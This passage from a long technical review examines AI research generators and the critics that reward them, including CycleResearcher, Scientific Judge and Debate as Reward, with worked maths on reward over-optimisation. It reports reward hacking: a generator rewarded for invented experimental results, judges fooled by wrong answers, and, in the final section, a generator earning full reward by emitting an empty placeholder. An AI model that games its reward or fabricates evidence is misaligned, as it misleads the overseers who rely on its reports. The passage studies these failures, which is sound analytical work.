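Here |*y*| is the number of tokens and β is a scaling constant. Dividing by the length stops a long paper from getting a lower value just because it has more tokens. For a preferred paper *y* with subscript *w* and a dispreferred one with subscript *l*, the full loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - \gamma\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x),$$

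where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The margin γ is the lead that the preferred paper should have, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

For example, suppose β is 2, γ is 0.5, and the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the preferred paper and −1.1 for the other. Multiplying by β gives values of −2.0 and −2.2, so the preferred paper leads by 0.2. This is less than the margin γ, and the first term is 0.85. If training widens the lead to 1.0, the first term falls to 0.47.

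The first term depends only on the difference between the two papers. Training can therefore reduce it by making both papers less likely, as long as the dispreferred one drops faster, and the generator may drift into text that resembles neither. The second term, an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred paper, counteracts this. Weng and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them one at a time from the 12-billion-weight generator:

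| Training | Critic's average score | Papers the critic accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.36 | 35.1% |
| Without repeated rounds | 5.21 | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 5.12 | 29.8% |
| Without the likelihood term | 4.91 | 12.0% |

Without the likelihood term, the generator repeated itself and made serious errors, and its papers scored lower than those from a generator trained without the pairs. The complete method scored only 0.24 points higher than fine-tuning alone, even though the generator had trained against the same critic that scored its papers.

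Larger generators did no better. The 72-billion-weight version scored 5.38 and the 123-billion-weight version scored 5.15. Papers in the fine-tuning data average 28,000 tokens, but during preference training the team cut text off after 10,000 tokens for the two larger models and 18,000 for the smallest. The larger models may therefore have learned little from the preference pairs about how to write up results.

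### Rewarding the look of evidence

Weng and colleagues openly state that, to speed up training, they required the generator to invent its experimental results instead of running experiments. CycleReviewer reads only the text of a paper, so it couldn't distinguish real results from invented ones and rewarded papers for appearing to have evidence.

In the ICLR papers that CycleReviewer learned from, a strong table of results was evidence that the method worked, because authors normally had to run experiments to get one. CycleResearcher can write the same table whether or not its method works. Suppose three generated papers on skipping easy pictures claim to cut training time by 5%, 20% and 38%, all without losing accuracy. The paper claiming 38% may well score highest, and training would then make such claims more common. Since reviewers distrust results that look too good, the critic may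 give the highest scores to numbers that are impressive but believable, and these are also the hardest to identify when they are false.

Other AI reviewers also have trouble with invented evidence. In *BadScientist* (2025), they recommended many fabricated papers for acceptance, often after raising concerns about the papers' integrity. The acceptance rate reached 82% in some set-ups, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026).

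Weng and colleagues also published one paper with real experiments. CycleResearcher designed the experiments and OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the code, which cost about $20 and took six hours of computing. CycleResearcher then wrote up the results, but parts of its text contradict them. For example, it wrote that weight decay, a common training technique, improved accuracy on unseen data, but the table beside this claim shows accuracy of 0.5% with weight decay and 1.5% without it.

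### The critic's scores beside people's

Weng and colleagues generated up to 100 papers with CycleResearcher and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest. The average score rose from 5.36 with a single paper to 7.02 with the best of 100. CycleReviewer's average score for papers accepted at conferences was only 5.69.

Three experts in language processing then used ICLR's guidelines to rate papers from the best-of-100 procedure. They also rated papers by AI Scientist, an earlier system from Sakana AI that runs its own experiments.

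| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at a conference | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| Submitted to ICLR 2024 | – | 5.5 |
| Preprints from arXiv | 5.24 | – |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, single paper | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.6 points below. The accepted papers differ between the two columns because CycleReviewer scored papers from several conferences, while the human average is for ICLR 2024.

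The human sample is small. Each expert read ten papers from each system, matched to the expert's interests and without authors' names. If scores varied as much as they do at ICLR, the average of 4.8 has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4, depending on whether all three read the same ten papers. The ICLR averages also come from the conference's own reviewers, who may have been more generous than these three experts. Mixing some real ICLR submissions into the experts' reading would have shown whether they were.

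The experts' preference for CycleResearcher over AI Scientist doesn't have this problem, because the same people rated both. But Weng and colleagues don't mention telling the experts that CycleResearcher's results were invented, and if the experts didn't know, even 4.8 is too high.

AI Scientist's papers also help to separate the experts' harshness from the effect of optimisation, because CycleReviewer had no part in training AI Scientist or selecting its papers. CycleReviewer scored these papers 0.7 points higher than the experts did, compared with 2.2 points higher for the selected CycleResearcher papers. Harshness would therefore explain about 0.7 points of the 2.2-point gap, leaving 1.5 unexplained. This is a rough estimate, partly because CycleReviewer and the experts may have rated different AI Scientist papers.

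### How selection inflates a score

Most of the remaining gap could come from selection alone. If 100 scores follow a normal distribution, the highest averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-100 selection raised CycleReviewer's score by 1.66 points, so the standard deviation among candidates was about 0.66. The top paper is usually both better than average and overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

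Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the real part of the gain. If a critic's scores follow the earlier model of quality plus independent error, and both parts are normally distributed, the expected quality of a paper with score *s* is

$$E[q \mid s] = \bar{s} + R\,(s - \bar{s}),$$

where *s* with a bar is the average score and *R* is the critic's reliability, the share of its scores' variance that comes from quality. Only the fraction *R* of the gain is real:

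| Reliability | Real gain | Expected quality | Expected expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.19 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 5.69 | 5.0 |

The last column subtracts the 0.7 points for the experts' harshness. The experts' actual average was 4.8, which fits a reliability of 0.2 better than one of 0.5, but the sample is too small to rule out the higher value.

Other evidence also makes a reliability near 0.2 plausible. DeepReview tested two smaller CycleReviewers on ICLR 2024 papers, and the larger one's scores had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human scores. Dividing by 0.81, the ceiling set by noise in the human scores, gives a correlation with quality of about 0.42, and squaring that gives a reliability of 0.18. One model wrote all of CycleResearcher's candidates, so they probably differ less in quality than ICLR submissions do, which would lower the reliability further.

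Some of the error may come from luck in a single run of the critic. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 100, the average score from the harshest simulated reviewer rose from 3.52 to 6.01, while the kindest reviewer's rose only from 6.72 to 8.02. CycleReviewer's later reviews depend on its first and harshest one, so if its reviews vary from run to run, selection will favour papers whose first review happened to be mild. Running the critic again on the selected papers would reveal this, but Weng and colleagues don't report doing so.

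### Laws of over-optimisation

Independent, normally distributed errors make selection less useful than it looks but never harmful, because quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues found that real critics can do worse. They studied general question-answering and used a large reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, optimised generators against the small models, and used the large one to measure the "gold score".

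They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. For best-of-*n* this is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For *n* = 100, the formula gives 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). For the best of three, it gives only 0.43 nats. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the formula is, strictly, an upper bound.

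With *d* for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves for best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In these formulas, α reflects how quickly optimisation improves quality at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's mistakes start to outweigh the improvement (this β is unrelated to SimPO's). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

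The best-of-*n* curve peaks where *d* = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak is at 12 candidates, and choosing the best of 100 gives a gain of 0.46, compared with 0.63 at the peak. Weng and colleagues tested 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 candidates but plotted only the critic's scores, which kept rising. Expert ratings for each number of candidates would have shown whether quality had peaked.

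Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to candidates unlike those the reward model was trained on. CycleReviewer scored such candidates from the start, because it was trained on papers with real experiments. In Gao's experiments, larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. KL divergence can't be used to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-*n*.

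Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that, like SimPO, learn directly from preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse, so SimPO's division by length may offer little protection.

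Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, real quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows, so a developer with some trustworthy ratings can search for the best *n*. They also recommend hedging by drawing a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. Hedging may not help much everywhere, since *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit in a robotics experiment with 75 candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) got better results by lowering the scores of unfamiliar candidates, after which quality kept improving as *n* grew.

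More training data for the critic also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed quality, that the real gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the critic's training data, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. At 3.6 nats the first limit is 2.7 standard deviations, slightly more than the 2.5 that a perfect critic would gain from 100 candidates. The second limit grows roughly with the square root of log *M*, so going from 4,000 comparisons to 400,000 raises it by only about a quarter. The predicted growth fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, although a model supplied the preferences there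 too.

Wahi points out that a generator can do a lot of damage even with a small divergence if the critic's mistakes involve text the generator already tends to write. CycleResearcher is in this position, since every paper it writes has invented results and selection only has to favor the most convincing ones.

Mathematics problems show the effect clearly because their answers can be checked. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two small generators to solve school problems, with rewards from a judge, a fixed language model that didn't see the correct answers. With one judge, the share of the smaller generator's answers that were accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In one example, a judge accepted a solution that was right until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Directly rewarding correct answers raised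 the larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, but none of the judges produced a clear improvement. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less.

CycleReviewer was also kept fixed, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator could learn superficial patterns that CycleReviewer overrates. They plan to update the two models together. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a similar remedy in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retraining a reward model in each round on new preferences between the current generator's answers. Over-optimisation decreased but hadn't disappeared after four rounds, and most versions improved little after the third. A larger model supplied the new preferences in that experiment, but for CycleResearcher, people would have to review new generated papers in every round, which would be expensive.

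### A second critic from the same reviews

To check whether CycleResearcher had exploited its critic, Weng and colleagues trained a second critic from the same base model, Mistral-Large-2, on the 782 Review-5k papers they had held back from CycleReviewer. The second critic gave CycleResearcher's papers an average score of 5.29, compared with 5.36 from CycleReviewer, and accepted 28.65% of them, compared with 31.07%. Weng and colleagues report the drop in the average score as 0.14, but their own figures give 0.07. They take the small difference as a sign that CycleResearcher learned real research skills.

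The check can detect only errors that the two critics don't share. Both were trained on ICLR 2024 reviews and started from the same model, so they probably share the reviewers' biases as well as Mistral's. Neither could detect that the results were invented. Suppose that 20% of the variance in each critic's scores comes from quality, 50% from shared bias and 30% from the critic's own random error. Choosing the best of 100 papers by the first critic's score would then raise that score by 1.66 points. The second critic's score would rise by 70% of that, or 1.16 points, although the real gain in quality would be only 0.33.

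Weng and colleagues applied the second critic only to ordinary papers, not to the selected ones. Preference training had raised CycleReviewer's average for ordinary papers by just 0.24, and they don't report the second critic's scores for papers generated before that training. Without this comparison, a score of 5.29 means little. Review scores in the test set averaged 5.53, so a critic that had learned almost nothing from its 782 papers and gave everything a middling score could have produced a similar result.

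A second critic built on a different model would be better, but still not enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained generators against judges that reason before they give a score. The generators learned to mislead those judges in a way that also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) used another critic, DeepReviewer, to compare AI-written papers. DeepReviewer isn't fully independent of CycleReviewer, since it also learned from ICLR 2024 reviews, but it still scored CycleResearcher's published papers below Jr. AI Scientist's.

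*MLReplicate* (2026) compared six systems that write papers and found that CycleResearcher's papers needed the most manual correction, including fixes to incomplete references.

A stronger check would start by having experts rate a mix of CycleResearcher's ordinary papers, its best-of-100 papers and real submissions, without knowing where each paper came from. Their ratings would show how much of the 1.66-point gain was real. The experts would also need records of how the system did the work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites an experiment in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written papers. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when they also had such records. *FARS* (2026), a report on an automated research system, combines expert reviews with an audit of the material behind each paper.

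CycleResearcher's papers with invented results have no such material to audit. Someone would have to run the experiments that its high-scoring and low-scoring papers describe and see whether the high-scoring methods work more often.

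## Scientific Judge: learning from citations and testing on review scores

Critics can also learn from citations, which come from researchers who use a paper rather than from its reviewers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact. They trained a critic called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations. They then tested it on review scores and used it as the reward model for Scientific Thinker, which generates research ideas.

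### 720,341 pairs of abstracts

The team define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect over its whole future:

$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E[c_t(p)],$$

where *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of citations paper *p* receives in period *t*. This sum can be infinite, so they compare two papers by the difference between their running totals. If the difference approaches a positive limit or grows without end, the first paper has more impact.

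A paper's eventual citation total is unknown, so the training labels are based on citation counts to date. The training pairs come from 2.1 million arXiv papers published up to the end of 2024. Each pair contains papers from the same subcategory and about the same time, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more heavily than others. The paper with more citations is labeled as preferred. A pair qualifies only if the counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, papers with 20 and 12 citations qualify, but papers with 30 and 22 do not, because the difference is only 27% of the higher count.

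Physics supplied 83% of the resulting pairs and computer science about 10%, whereas critics trained on reviews learn almost entirely from machine learning.

Scientific Judge is given each paper's title, abstract and publication date, but not its authors or full text. OpenMOSS's *SciJudge 4B 2605*, the page published with a small version of the model, includes the full prompt, which states that today is 10 December 2025 and asks which paper has the higher citation count. A paper from December 2024 would have had only about a year to collect citations, so its count is a poor measure of long-term impact.

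The team trained the judge with GRPO, the group-based method described earlier. For each pair, the model writes eight answers, each with reasoning and a final choice. A correct choice gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If six of the eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight make the same choice, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The reward depends only on the choice, so a correct answer with bad reasoning gets the same reward as one with good reasoning.

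### Why untrained models score below 50%

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. To guard against this, Tong and colleagues put every test pair to the model twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right. This changes what chance performance looks like:

| How the model chooses | Correct in either order alone | Correct in both orders |
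|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first paper | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Picks a paper at random but sticks to it | 50% | 50% |

A very low score therefore indicates inconsistency more than bad judgement. On 160 pairs of biology papers, an untrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights got 5.0%. Training raised this to 42.5%, still below the 50% that a model with no knowledge of biology could get by guessing and keeping the same guess when the papers were swapped. Large gains by small models may mostly come from learning to ignore the order of the papers.

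The measure is more informative for larger models. The 30-billion-weight Qwen model was already fairly consistent before training, with a score of 65.0% on the same biology pairs, and training raised this to 70.6%. The 4-billion-weight model went from 53.1% to 56.3%, a gain of five pairs.

### Predicting citations

The main test in SciJudgeBench, the team's benchmark, has 1,000 pairs of papers that the judge didn't see in training. The 30-billion-parameter Scientific Judge got 82.7% of them right, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a far more general model from OpenAI, got 81.6%. The difference is 11 pairs, which could easily be chance, but matching GPT-5.4 with a fairly small open model is a good result. OpenMOSS reports that training raised the 4-billion-parameter version from 58.1% to 77.3%.

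Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, using citation counts from July 2026. The larger judge got 83.1% right. Some of those papers came out before the underlying Qwen model, so its training data could have included them or discussions of them. The team therefore separately analyzed 194 pairs published from September to December, after the model's release. On these, training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, which is good evidence that the judge can forecast early citations without having memorized which papers became famous.

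The test pairs are easier than most choices a developer would face, though. In the main test, the two papers' citation counts had to differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) followed 1,527 submissions to ICML 2023, another large machine-learning conference, for 16 months. The submissions received 14.73 citations on average, but a few hits, including one with 979, raised that average considerably. Only a quarter had 11 or more. Over a similar period, fewer than a quarter of such papers would therefore reach the 32 citations needed to be the more cited paper in a main-test pair. The test mostly measures whether the judge can tell a hit from an ordinary paper, and gives little evidence of how well it ranks ordinary papers.

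*FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) set models a harder task, ranking papers within three fast-moving subfields, such as image generation, without removing close calls. It measured impact by combining citations with software popularity and online attention. The predictions of general language models and of Scientific Judge correlated with impact much better in some months than in others. Ding and colleagues were promoting their own method, which tracks how topics develop over time, and Scientific Judge wasn't trained to predict their combined measure. Still, a critic that performs well when the gaps between papers are wide may be unreliable within one narrow field, where a developer would probably use it.

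### Controls for author, institution and topic

A judge could predict citations by recognising prominent authors or fashionable topics, so the team built two further tests. In the first, each of the 541 pairs contains two papers by the same computer-science professor, from the same quarter and subcategory, so a judge that relied only on the reputation of authors and institutions would do no better than chance. The second has 245 pairs of papers on closely related topics, as measured by a model that compares their titles and abstracts.

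These controls are useful but don't rule out other shortcuts. Two papers by the same professor can differ in how fashionable their topics are, and two papers on the same topic can differ in how boldly their abstracts are worded. Neither test measures whether the judge would still choose correctly if someone rewrote both abstracts in the same plain style.

The judge's written reasoning suggests that it does use prominence when it can. Given Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models and a paper about software for extracting information from documents, it correctly chose the Gemini report and gave the product's "brand power" as a reason. That is sensible for predicting citations, but not for judging the quality of a research idea.

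### Do citations and reviews measure the same thing?

Surprisingly, a judge trained on citations got 88.5% of pairs right when the labels came from ICLR review scores. Tong and colleagues conclude that it has learned patterns of community preference that extend beyond citations. But the judge got only 82.7% right on citations, which it was trained to predict, so the ICLR pairs are probably easier.

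The way the team chose the pairs makes this almost certain. From submissions between 2017 and 2026, they kept those whose reviewers were relatively confident and agreed with each other. They then kept only the top and bottom tenth by average rating in each year, and paired high-rated papers with low-rated ones. The median rating gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. If a critic's scores and the review scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the critic puts a random pair of papers in the right order with probability

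$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

A critic whose scores have a correlation of 0.4 with review scores would rank 63% of ordinary pairs correctly. But papers in the top and bottom tenths are on average about 3.5 standard deviations apart in review score, and the same critic would get about 86% of those pairs right. The judge's 88.5% therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 and an accuracy of about 65% on ordinary pairs, close to the 64% that DeepReviewer, which was trained on reviews, achieved on ICLR 2025 papers. The judge may be somewhat better than this estimate because each pair was scored in both orders, or worse because the test papers were selected for agreement among their reviewers.

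Even 65% would be respectable for a judge that reads only abstracts and learned from citations. It may do this well because good research attracts both citations and high scores, and abstracts give some indication of quality. Another possible explanation is that reviewers and citing researchers share tastes in topic and style, such as a liking for new methods with broad claims.

The ICLR pairs can't separate these explanations, because the procedure didn't match papers by topic. In the published example, a theoretical paper about graph neural networks, rated 10, is paired with a paper about classifying sentiment in Amharic, rated 0. Scientific Judge chose the first partly because it suited the conference. In its reasoning, it also discussed which paper ICLR would accept, not which would be cited more, so it seems to have relied on prior knowledge of ICLR. In an earlier version of the results,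 the 30-billion-weight model got 76.8% on ICLR pairs before any training on citations, so much of the apparent transfer didn't come from that training.

Other evidence suggests that the shared signal is limited. As discussed earlier, review scores correlate only weakly with later citations among accepted papers. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) used six measures of a paper to predict a seventh. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in citation impact but only 17% in journal prestige, even though citation impact was one of the six measures used to predict prestige. If journal editors and citing researchers rewarded the same quality, journal prestige should have been easier to predict. A better test of transfer would use ICLR papers from the same year and topic, including pairs with close ratings.

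### A tournament among the generator's own ideas

Scientific Thinker takes the title and abstract of a published paper and proposes a follow-up idea in the same form. The team trained it on 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025, with the 4-billion-parameter Scientific Judge as the reward model. The judge compares papers instead of scoring them, so the team needed a way to turn its choices into rewards.

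They used a round-robin tournament. The generator writes several ideas for the same paper, the judge compares each with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Suppose the published paper is about skipping easy pictures when training image classifiers, and the generator writes four ideas:

| Idea | Wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip easy text when training language models | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
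| Build a benchmark for comparing skipping rules | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| Skip easy frames in video | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Prove when skipping is safe | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

GRPO then updates the generator with these advantages. In the real training, the generator wrote eight ideas per paper, which makes 28 comparisons.

A tournament suits this kind of judge because it needs no scoring scale, and the judge's general leniency or harshness can't affect the result. But it discards information about absolute quality, so four terrible ideas can earn the same rewards as four excellent ones.

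The average reward is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. With an ordinary reward model, a developer can check whether human ratings rise along with the score. Here the average reward can't rise, so detecting over-optimisation would require comparing ideas from later in training with earlier ones.

The invented table also illustrates a gap in the judge's training, which used pairs from the same subcategory. Scientific Thinker's instructions allow it to move an idea to another task or field, so the judge may have to compare an idea about language models with one about video. It wasn't trained to discount the difference in the two fields' popularity, so it may favor the language-model idea because more people work on language models.

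The KL penalty was much weaker for the generator, Scientific Thinker, than for Scientific Judge (coefficients of 0.001 and 0.03), which gave Scientific Thinker a lot of freedom to adapt to the judge's preferences.

### An untrained judge already gave 73.0%

The team compared Scientific Thinker with the Qwen model it was trained from. Each model proposed one idea for each of 200 papers, and GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea would be cited more. The 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker won 81.5% of the comparisons.

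The most revealing result comes from a second generator, which the team trained in the same way but with an ordinary 4-billion-weight Qwen model as the reward model, without any training on citations. The table gives each generator's win rate over the base model, first for papers from the same months as the training papers and then for later ones:

| Reward model | Same months | Later months |
|---|---|---|
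| Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Untrained Qwen model | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A generator that was no better than its base model would win 50% of the time. Scientific Thinker gained 31.5 points over that 50%, and an untrained judge was enough to produce 23 of them, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement required no citation data. The remaining 8.5 points are about two standard errors, and the 12.5-point difference for later papers is about three, so training the judge on citations probably helps.

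The benefit of training the judge is harder to establish. The untrained judge scored only 58.1% on the citation test, yet strong language models still clearly preferred the generator trained with it. The untrained judge may have responded to some real signs of promising research, but it may also have rewarded a style that language models in general prefer. The evaluation can't distinguish these explanations because the three voting models received the same question that Scientific Judge had answered during training.

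Tong and colleagues defend the vote by noting that it was right on 84.4% of SciJudgeBench pairs. Those pairs are finished papers with very different citation counts. The vote could be much less accurate on two untested ideas from closely related generators.

In one published example, the starting paper found that a common kind of reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a language model explores. The base model proposed changing the language model before this training, while Scientific Thinker proposed adding a bonus for exploring uncertain solutions. All three voters chose Scientific Thinker's idea. Gemini called it "better-branded", and GLM-5 argued that researchers adopt and cite changes to a reward function faster than methods that require more retraining. These are reasonable predictions about citations, but they aren't reasons to think the method would work.

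Both ideas also describe experiments that never happened. According to Scientific Thinker's abstract, its method recovers more correct answers across mathematics, programming and science, and the base model's abstract contains similar claims. Like CycleReviewer, Scientific Judge can reward a generator for making up successful results. Asking only for the proposed method and a test plan would remove the most obvious opportunity to do so.

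The team also compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the three voting models. It won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, 58.5% with GLM-5 and 43.0% with Gemini, although each model also voted on its own ideas. Its average win rate against them rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. In all these comparisons, language models rather than human experts judged the ideas, and nobody carried out any of them. The team acknowledge both limitations and suggest implementing some of the ideas.

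A critic trained on reviews would have been an easy additional check. Its ratings would partly agree with Scientific Judge's, but its labels come from people who read whole papers, so it might rate ideas less favorably if the generator had only learned to make them sound highly citable.

### Citations or reviews as training data

Reviews arrive within months of submission, while citations take years to accumulate, and early counts can mislead. Huang and Zhou first compared ICLR 2025 review scores with citation counts in March 2026 and found a correlation of only 0.189. In August, using a different source of counts, they found the correlation of 0.57 given earlier. They attribute the weak early result to incomplete indexing of recent papers. If a critic had been trained on the March counts, missing citations would have distorted some of its labels. Waiting longer gives better labels but leaves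 the critic with older topics, a serious drawback in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

Citations also measure popularity more directly than reviews do. In one SciJudgeBench pair, an overview of YOLOv11, a new version of a widely used program for detecting objects in pictures, has more citations than a paper that introduces a new benchmark and method. Scientific Judge chose the second paper, partly for its novelty. The benchmark counted this as a mistake, though many reviewers would probably have agreed with the choice.

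Language models may be making this bias worse. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked the references that ten models produced when asked for academic text. The references that were real papers had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. As more researchers let models suggest references, citation counts will increasingly reflect which papers the models tend to cite, just as AI-written reviews contaminate review scores.

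Review scores partly reflect reviewers' judgment of whether the work is sound. Kargaran and colleagues found that ICLR's overall ratings correlate most strongly with reviewers' scores for contribution, followed by soundness. Citation counts don't include such a judgment, and researchers may cite a paper to criticise it. But a critic that reads only abstracts can't check soundness, whether it learns from citations or review scores.

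Citations and review scores mean different things in different fields. Citation habits vary, so Tong and colleagues matched papers by subcategory. Review scores need similar care, even within one conference. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR papers in 219 topics and found that a paper's topic helps to predict acceptance even after accounting for its score and year. In the most extreme case, papers with the same score were eight times as likely to be accepted in one topic as in another. The decisions may still have been fair, since papers with equal scores can differ in quality. But a critic trained on raw scores from all topics can learn differences between groups of reviewers as if they were differences between papers.

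Citations cover far more fields than reviews do. The 2.1 million papers in the Scientific Judge pool include work in mathematics, economics and biology, where public reviews are scarce. Reviews cover weak papers better. According to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), 18,789 submissions to ICLR 2026 have ratings, including 5,063 that their authors withdrew before a decision. Many such papers never enter the citation record. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found citation data for only 77.1% of 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Most of the rest were rejected papers that their authors had never posted on arXiv. Citation training data therefore include few of these weak papers, but a developer who wants to filter a generator's output needs a critic that can recognise weak work.

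## Debate as Reward: how a generator exploited its judge

Developers can use peer review to train a generator without training a critic on the reviews. Salimi and colleagues, who also ran the outside test of LDC, used decisions and review scores only to choose a set of good papers. Their generator receives the research question behind an accepted paper and proposes an idea. A prompted language model acts as the judge and gives the idea a reward of 1 if it matches the paper's abstract and 0 if it doesn't. In one training run, the generator learned to get a reward of 1 nearly every time without proposing anything.

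### Rewards for matching an accepted paper

The team started with papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and kept roughly the half with the highest review scores. One language model removed surveys and papers that only evaluate existing methods. Another turned each remaining paper into a question that states the problem without hinting at the solution. For example, a paper about an automated research assistant became a question about how to automate and speed up the generation of new research ideas. The generator, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, was trained on 320 such questions.

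Salimi and colleagues chose similarity over a direct quality score because they consider language models better at recognising a match than at judging novelty. Model judges did assess novelty poorly in the experiments described earlier. A matching reward also keeps the generator from gaining by inventing a successful experiment, as CycleResearcher could, because the judge ignores datasets and results. In addition, an idea that matches is one that researchers have carried out well enough to satisfy reviewers.

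*GIANTS* (2026) uses a similar reward. Its generator reads two earlier papers and tries to predict the insight of a later paper that builds on them. One Gemini model scores how similar the prediction is to the actual insight during training, and a newer Gemini model scores it in the final evaluation, which should expose exploits that work only on the first model.

The cost of this kind of reward is that a good idea earns nothing if it differs from the published one. Suppose a conference has accepted a paper about skipping easy pictures, and the question is how to train image classifiers faster. Salimi and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so an idea's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean:

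| Generated idea | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Skip pictures that the network already labels correctly | 1 | +0.75 |
| Start with small pictures and enlarge them during training | 0 | −0.25 |
| Train only on pictures taken at night | 0 | −0.25 |
| Show the network every picture twice as often | 0 | −0.25 |

The second idea may be as good as the accepted one, but training discourages it as strongly as it does the two bad ones. A generator earns the most reward by proposing the method researchers most probably used. This favours predictable ideas, which is a problem for a system meant to produce novel ones.

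It is also unclear how much peer review contributes. Another committee might have rejected about half of the accepted papers, judging by the NeurIPS experiments. Training a second generator to match rejected papers would show whether acceptance matters, but "Debate as Reward" doesn't report such a test.

Some matches may also come from memory. The team say they used only papers published after the generator's knowledge cutoff, which they give as September 2024. But ICLR 2024 took place in May 2024, and its submissions had been public since the previous autumn.

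### The empty placeholder

The generator is instructed to write some reasoning and then an answer. During training, it began to write "... your answer here ..." instead of an idea. The judge had the research question and the true abstract in its prompt. While reasoning about whether the generator's answer matched the abstract, the judge used the abstract to come up with an idea of its own in place of the missing one. It then compared this idea with the abstract, found that they matched closely and awarded 1.

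The average reward stayed near zero for the first six epochs (passes through the training questions). It then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh.

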